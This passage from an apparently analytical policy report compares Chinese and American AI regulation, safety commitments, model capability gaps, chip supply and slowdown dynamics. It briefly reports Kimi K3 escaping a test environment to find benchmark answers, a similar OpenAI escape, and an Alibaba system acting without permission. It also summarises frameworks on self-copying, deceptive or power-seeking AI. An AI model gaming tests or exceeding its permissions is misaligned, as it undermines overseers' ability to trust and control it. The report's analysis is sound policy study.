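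Zhang thinks leniency is risky. She expects it to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but fears that regulation will fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. She also warns that the signals of leniency are only as reliable as the rules behind them. The 2023 measures are "interim", and agencies can replace them more easily than the legislature can replace a law, so Beijing hasn't committed itself to staying lenient.

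### Where "light-touch" is accurate

The label "light-touch" suits some parts of Chinese AI regulation much better than others.

Chinese AI regulation is strict about content, and no American chatbot company faces anything similar. Providers must filter their training data, test their models on forbidden topics, screen user input and answer to a regulator that can keep a service off the market. In early 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and later that year Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a summary of several translated standards, concludes that they reflect the leadership's worry about output that the Party finds objectionable.

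**Consumer protection** is moderate and has strengthened since 2023. On paper, Chinese users have rights that many Americans lack, such as a way to keep their conversations out of training data, and parents can limit how long their children use a service. But a user harmed by a false answer may struggle to win a case against a provider that took reasonable care. The standard also includes requirements that would be extremely expensive to meet in full, such as obtaining consent from everyone whose personal information appears in the training data. Its translators at CSET doubt that these can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

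**Enforcement** is active but uneven. In July 2026 the internet regulator reported that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. The number of products is about ten times the number of services and applications on the register in April. Unless officials counted many products within a single service, most of the offenders can't have been registered, so the campaign probably fell mainly on small unlicensed apps. It is weak evidence of how regulators treat DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose compliance is hard to check from outside.

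For frontier capabilities, "light-touch" is accurate and may even overstate how much China regulates them. None of the rules described here limits how much compute a company may use or how capable its model may become. The 31 risks include promoting terrorism and endangering national security, but these describe forbidden content, so a model could avoid all 31 in its answers and still be able to break into computer networks. Chinese developers have also made safety commitments, but these are voluntary.

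Recent open-weight models suggest that the gap matters. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as combining sophisticated coding abilities with a "lack of guardrails". The filing rules apply to a chatbot that Moonshot runs for the Chinese public but do much less about copies that people download and alter abroad.

Premise 2 is therefore half right. It fails as an objection to most ordinary Western AI laws, because Chinese companies already have to label content, protect children and wait for clearance before launch. But it is largely true of training more capable models, which is what most concerns people who want to slow AI. If the United States limited that training now, Chinese law would have no matching limit.

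### The American comparison since June 2026

The usual contrast between a regulated China and a free American market also became less accurate in 2026. Trump's executive order of 2 June says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. The government soon held up releases anyway, placing export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and limiting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 until officials approved a wider launch in July.

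Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. No company had to take part, but every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner repeated the description in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October. The Center for American Progress is usually critical of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order an involuntary preapproval system in June.

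CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by contrast, cites the order as proof that the administration had little desire to regulate AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. Both are accurate about the text, but Conner's description better fits the events of June and July, because a company that needs official approval to launch its best model is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

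The administration completed the detailed framework in August but has kept it secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended meetings about it, as in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either criterion. The government gets up to 30 days to review a model before release, and must do so in a high-security setting that keeps detailed records of who has used the model.

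| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding measures and a recommended standard, both public | Voluntary framework, not public |
| What it covers | Public services that could influence opinion, however weak the model | The most capable closed models |
| What officials mainly look for | Forbidden content | National security risks, especially hacking |
| Research and internal use | Exempt | Not covered by the review before release |
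| Open-weight models | The provider must file a public service that runs on one | Excluded |

China therefore checks the output of many ordinary chatbots, while the United States checks the capabilities of a few exceptional models. An American developer of a frontier model probably now faces a more relevant safety check than a Chinese developer does, although the American check has no published standard and a company can't easily challenge the result.

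The last row has caused the most argument. The White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the testing, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress wrote in September that, as a result, Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. This fairly describes the leading models, but the exemption is for open models in general, so an American company that published its weights would benefit too.

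One practical reason for the exemption is that the framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Officials had considered other tools, such as requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed AI companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition.

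People who oppose American testing because of China can fairly complain that it may delay a closed American model by a month while a Chinese rival is available to download immediately. But the American government created that difference by exempting open models from testing, and could reduce it by restricting how American companies use untested models, without any change in Chinese law.

Neither country's system covers much of the work done inside AI labs. American officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions, and the Chinese measures exempt research altogether. In both countries, a company could use its strongest model internally to build the next one before any of these checks applied.

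## How China handles loss of control and other catastrophic risks

In mid-2026 China had no binding national rule that explicitly addressed the dangers of frontier AI and no recommended standard for them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). China's speeches, plans, guidelines and promises on dangers such as hacking and loss of control are mostly unenforceable.

They are still relevant to the China argument, both to whether China might stop on its own and to how much a Western slowdown would improve safety.

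### Official warnings and whom they bind

| Measure | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Government bodies, not developers |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Nobody |
| Xi Jinping's statements on human control | April 2025 and July 2026 | No company directly, though officials are expected to act on them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, version 2.0 | September 2025 | Nobody |
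| Draft export controls on AI hacking tools | October 2026 | Nobody yet, but exporters if the government adopts them |

At the April 2025 Politburo session that Zheng Nanning briefed, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. When he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he asked how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). He also wanted countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", in the translation quoted by the Center for American Progress. Those terms closely match categories in the AI Safety Governance Framework, so his speechwriters may have drawn on it.

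The framework is the most detailed official text on loss of control. A national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre produced it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework does not rule out that a future AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. It also lists the danger that models will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. None of the rules on chatbots grades systems by intelligence.

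The Future of Life Institute interprets the framework as a sign that the government intends to write national standards for frontier risks soon. That is plausible, because Chinese companies often start to comply with guidance and drafts before they become law. But the standards did not exist when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, more than eight months after the framework came out.

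The emergency plan briefly mentions AI safety as one of the hazards officials should prepare for, along with epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives ministries and provinces a reason to decide in advance who would respond to an AI accident, but it does little to prevent one.

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign governments and scientists a point of contact, but it cannot make a company hand over a model for testing.

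The nearest thing to a hard rule is a draft from October 2026, in which China proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that officials cited the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The draft treats a capability as dangerous, while the chatbot rules are mainly about what a model says. However, it would not restrict what Chinese laboratories build. It could also affect open-weight developers if regulators counted publishing a model's weights as an export, though that is a guess.

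### What the laboratories have promised and published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about their safety work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave companies slight credit for signing such documents, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

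Zhipu had made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It joined American and European companies in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. As of the institute's 2026 assessment, Zhipu had still not published one, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek. All five American companies in the index had.

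Chinese companies could build on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published in July 2025. It covers hacking, biological weapons, manipulation of people, and several routes to loss of control, such as AI that deceives its developers or improves itself unsupervised. It sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the "red line", its developer should suspend its development or release.

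The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models against these thresholds. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. No model reached the yellow line for hacking, but Moonshot's own tests in 2026 show that this result is now badly out of date.

Few Chinese developers publish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or copy itself to other computers. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all received an F for risk assessment in the index because the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Moonshot, which the institute did not rate, has since published one such test, on hacking. Other companies may run tests that they keep private or show only to officials, but outsiders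 cannot easily tell whether they do.

Better testing might have caught some incidents that have already happened. Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The incident was smaller than the OpenAI escape disclosed a month earlier, but in both cases the aim was a higher test score. The institute also records an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission. Its reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly.

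### How Chinese and American companies score

The index is the most recent independent comparison. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, each covering the areas they knew best, then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas. The grades below cover four of the six areas and leave out the French company Mistral, which came last.

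| Company | Country | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
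| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. But nationality doesn't reliably predict a single company's score, since xAI ranks below both Zhipu and Alibaba. The Chinese companies do best on current harms (safety benchmarks, privacy and known incidents), which is also the area closest to what Chinese regulators check.

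The existential safety column matters most for loss of control. It grades companies on whether they have a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and whether they do research towards one. The three Chinese companies fail, but the best American grade is only a D+. The reviewers criticised the Chinese companies for leaving the problem entirely to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". The government has not set any requirements for these risks, so nobody is in charge of them.

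American practice has also worsened in one respect, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do, which brings the China argument into company policy. In principle, an American company could cite a Chinese competitor's lack of a published safety framework as grounds to relax its own.

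These scores deserve some caution. The institute campaigns to slow AI, although it left the grading to outsiders. It relied mainly on public documents, which favours American companies because they are used to publishing them, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the survey. The institute tried to correct for this by briefing the reviewers on Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi, the head of the Beijing safety institute. It also said it was unclear whether an American company is more likely to keep its own voluntary promise than a Chinese company is to follow a draft standard. The index is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers disclose less about catastrophic risk, but weaker evidence that they take less care.

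### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of safeguards on open models

With its next release, the Chinese developer Moonshot went beyond what the rules required. The British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

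In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by giving K3 much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The company found that hacking ability rose steadily with the amount of post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material mixed into the general training data and security exercises among the tasks the model practised. Moonshot had not intended to train this ability, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

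It then measured the effect of the removal. In the test, the model receives a short hint, along with the source code and finished version of a widely used program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing, with the usual defences switched on. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released on 81%.

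An attacker could therefore expect to exploit 162 of 200 such flaws with the released model, instead of 181. This is a real reduction, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both numbers, which developers rarely do. But K3 had scored only 33.3% on the same test, equivalent to about 67 of 200, so the extra training added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 4 November. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use, block an account or add a new filter overnight, but none of this works once people have their own copies. Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests is also a weak defence, because a user with modest resources can train it to stop refusing. Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer, since the user has to teach the model what it never learned. With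 a success rate of 81%, however, the model has little left to learn. The British institute had already warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that its model does not let attackers do anything they couldn't do already. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that security experts rarely look at. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so a criminal who wanted a free model already had a slightly better one. This supports Moonshot's defence, but it also means the filtering made little difference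 to the total danger.

Moonshot's standard sets no fixed limit because it is defined by what others have released. Each time the best closed models become more capable, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model and still keep its promise. If American companies slowed down and Moonshot kept its promise, it would also have to hold back the hacking abilities of its open models. Few people would base a policy on one company's promise about one capability, but it is a small example of Chinese releases depending on the pace of American ones.

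The principle applies only to what Moonshot publishes. The company trained the 90.5% version to make the comparison, and its promise does not prevent it from using such a model internally.

### Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe

Several of China's most senior computer scientists have signed warnings stronger than anything Chinese companies have written. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Yao and Zhang also signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on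 developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

The Party evidently tolerates these people's warnings and sometimes gives them a platform. Xi wrote Yao a letter of praise in June 2024. In its resolution on reform a month later, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Zeng Yi has discussed superintelligence in the People's Daily.

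It is harder to show that the scientists have changed policy. Officials could have reached the same conclusions from foreign research or from watching the models improve, and the leadership also listens to experts who want faster progress. The scientists' influence on companies appears even weaker. Zhipu wants a "fully self-training" model, which seems to conflict with a red line against AI improving itself without human approval, although a company could technically comply by approving each step.

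### Whether the safety language is only diplomacy

A sceptic can point out that Beijing gains from talking about safety whether or not it is sincere. Such talk makes China look responsible to other countries and helps it present American policy as the real danger. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) lists Xi's demand for human control under the same heading as his complaint about countries that overstretch the concept of national security.

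Before the talks planned for September 2026, China's state broadcaster published two principles for discussing AI with the United States. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States must show that any rules also bind its own companies, and the broadcaster singled out Anthropic for criticism. The Center for American Progress, citing Zilan Qian, notes that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways, so even an agreement on it might mean little.

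The sceptical reading doesn't fully explain why China also raises these risks at home. Xi made his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, and the emergency plan is an instruction to Chinese officials. *Qiushi*, which warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, is written mainly for Party members. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have less reason to warn its own officials.

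The Party also has a selfish reason to sincerely fear losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Party's rule by causing chaos across the country. But the center thinks Beijing probably sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, because Beijing believes its own laboratories are under control. If so, Chinese leaders could be sincerely afraid and still do little at home. They would make speeches about human control and demand restraint from Washington, just as a cynical government would.

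Speeches therefore can't settle the question, and actions that require some sacrifice would be better evidence. The draft export controls are modest evidence, since they might cost Chinese software companies some sales. A rule requiring DeepSeek or Zhipu to test new models for dangerous capabilities before using them internally would be much harder to explain as diplomacy, because it would slow work that foreigners can hardly see.

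## How far China is behind and what a slowdown would do to the gap

By the latest count, China's best open-weight model is about three months behind the best American model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares them on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

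Even this simple figure depends on which release date is used. The lag was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot first offered Kimi, and 64 days on 4 November, when it published the model's weights. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so China leads among open models by about three months. If a Chinese company kept a better model closed, this comparison would not include it.

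The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. It found that from 2023 to December 2025 every frontier model came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were an average of four months and 8 points behind.

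A four-month lag doesn't quite match an 8-point gap. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The mismatch is probably because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model can be many points behind the new leader and still match a model that led only a few months earlier.

### Why the estimates disagree

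Honest estimates of the gap can differ widely, as they did after the release of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In July, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a text ranking run by the testing site Arena. American leaders had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, which Axios suggested had collapsed. Analysts in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) spoke of a gap of "weeks".

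Three days later, the British and American testing institutes published their results on hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

Other tests were just as uneven. The Decoder reported that K3 came first in a ranking of front-end code, the part of a website that users see, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. That ranking is based on people's preferences, and people can easily see whether a web page looks good. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. Raschka put the overall gap at 95 days when K3 was released.

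A model can also score higher on a public test because its developer deliberately prepared it for the test or because the questions leaked into its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern in Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older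 Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

Easy tests can hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on one set of school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 got 100%, scores too close to the maximum to show how far apart the models are. CAISI therefore estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

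SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, handled outdated tests differently. It divided the years since 2023 into eras and set the best result in each at 100. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already released its stronger o1 model, so DeepSeek had not caught up with the frontier.

The measured gap also depends on which older American model one compares against, since scores rarely match exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, the one scoring just below, or a smooth line through all the scores. The model above usually came out later, so choosing it, as Raschka does, makes the gap look shorter. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give an example from hacking tests. Zhipu's GLM-5.3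 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so the gap was six months measured from GPT-5.5 or seven from GPT-5.4.

A few headline numbers give the gap in scores rather than time. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart on a public leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is 11 to 12 points behind on Artificial Analysis's other index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on that scale normally rise.

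Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in hacking ability than it had a year before. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier.

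| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | What the test covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | 8 months |
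| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General ability | 7 months on average |

All of these estimates use released models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If the best of these is three months ahead of Fable 5.2 and Moonshot has no better unreleased model, the real gap would be six months, not three. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though they have fewer chips to train them on.

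Six months is a reasonable working figure, but anything from three to nine would fit the evidence.

### Chips, smuggling and rented computers

America's biggest advantage is compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese companies can't easily make up the difference at home. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, which they calculated by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the power of each chip.

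*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. It estimates that the site had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and would remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so that isn't the cause of the gap.

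Smuggling is one of two ways Chinese developers have added to their chip supply. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips now seemed real, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

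Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and train models on them without any chip crossing the border. In October the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) At an assumed price of $30,000 per smuggled chip, $3 billion buys 100,000 chips. Renting therefore looks like a much larger source than smuggling, although Malaysia is only one smuggling route. Because of renting, Chinese developers use more than the 10% of computing power located in China.

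A US rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply those companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The October forecast predates the rule, so it is probably now too high. How much too high depends on enforcement, which requires cloud companies to find out who is really behind a customer's account.

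### Whether export controls slow China or make it self-reliant

The gap between American and Chinese models didn't obviously widen after the first sweeping US chip controls of October 2022. Chinese models were about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, and closer than that in early 2026. Critics can fairly say that the controls failed to stop China from keeping up, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. The controls were also far from complete while Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent access to them.

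The best evidence that chips matter comes from Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies have some reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule they want lifted, but it would be odd for a company that is raising money to spread this story if it were baseless.

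In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the American lead, then three to six months, to grow to nine. Both forecasts were made when the rule was less than two weeks old.

Critics of export controls argue that they create the Chinese chip industry they were meant to prevent. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, whose sales then pay for better chips. Parekh gives this some support, describing Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, as increasingly central to Chinese AI. But China has wanted its own chips since at least 2017 and already favours them with subsidies and procurement rules, so American policy is only part of the cause.

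Export controls on Nvidia chips give Huawei customers, but controls on chip-making tools limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030, but think it probably won't catch up with Nvidia because the controls restrict its most important ways to grow. If they are right, the controls both encourage Chinese self-reliance and delay it, and the delay matters more for a slowdown in the next two or three years.

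### What Chinese developers learn from American ones

Distillation could make up for some of the missing chips, because copying a stronger model's answers takes far fewer resources than working out how to produce them. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

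According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington saw Chinese developers' use of US models in training as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of the three was named, and none gave a figure for how much it mattered.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for attacks, which would leave a company copying their models with fewer good examples to learn from. But K3.1 Pro became far better at hacking within three months, and Moonshot traced the improvement to its own additional training. Some of that training could also have used American models' outputs, so the case is weak evidence for or against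 the distillation explanation.

Better methods also let a developer do more with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. GPT-5, released three months before Kimi, scored 150 with perhaps 16 times Kimi's computing power, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

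Some of these methods come from published research, which China both draws on and contributes to. It produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford index. Published methods help a follower reach a known level with less compute, but reaching a new level first usually requires many failed experiments, and having more chips helps with those.

### A simple model of a slowdown

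A model invented for this report can show what these facts mean for a slowdown. Its inputs are assumptions, including that both countries normally move at the same speed. Progress is measured in months at normal pace, so a year of normal work produces 12 months of progress.

- L is the leader's lead in months.
- r is the fraction of normal pace to which the leader slows, so r = 0 is a pause.
- T is the length of the slowdown in months.
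- d is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's, through distillation for example.

During the slowdown the leader makes rT months of progress. The follower makes (1 − d)T months through its own work. The rest of its progress slows along with the leader and adds drT. Adding the leader's progress to the original lead and subtracting the follower's gives the gap afterwards:

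L + rT − (1 − d)T − drT = **L − (1 − d)(1 − r)T**

Suppose the leader is 8 months ahead and works at half pace for a year. The lead shrinks to 2 months if none of the follower's progress depends on the leader (d = 0), but only to 5 months if half of it does (d = 0.5).

The lead runs out when T = L / ((1 − d)(1 − r)). For three possible leads, that gives the following number of months:

| Lead | Pause, d = 0 | Pause, d = 0.5 | Half pace, d = 0 | Half pace, d = 0.5 |
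|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Nobody has measured d, and it probably isn't constant. A follower that is six months behind still has six months of American progress to copy, so a slowdown might not affect it at first. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, and a developer that relied entirely on copying could never take the lead. The model therefore underestimates how fast the gap would close at the start of a slowdown and perhaps overestimates it towards the end.

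The effect on the gap also depends on whether the leader slows training or only releases. Distillation requires access to a model, so a company that delays releases but keeps training gives imitators nothing new to distill, without slowing its own progress. That would protect its lead but do little to address concerns about the models it is training.

The follower's pace could also change. If export controls cut it by a quarter, the follower in the example would make 9 months of progress in the year instead of 12, and the lead would shrink to 5 months even with d = 0. If every Chinese developer slowed by half, as Moonshot fears for its own releases, America could also slow by half without its lead shrinking. But Beijing might see a Western slowdown as an opportunity and put more money and chips into its best labs.

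**AI that speeds up AI research** is the most serious omission. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, and the leader is 6 months from that level at the normal pace. The follower is again 8 months behind and copies nothing. Without a slowdown, the leader reaches the level in month 6 and the follower in month 14. In those 8 months, the leader makes 16 months of progress at the normal pace, so its lead doubles.

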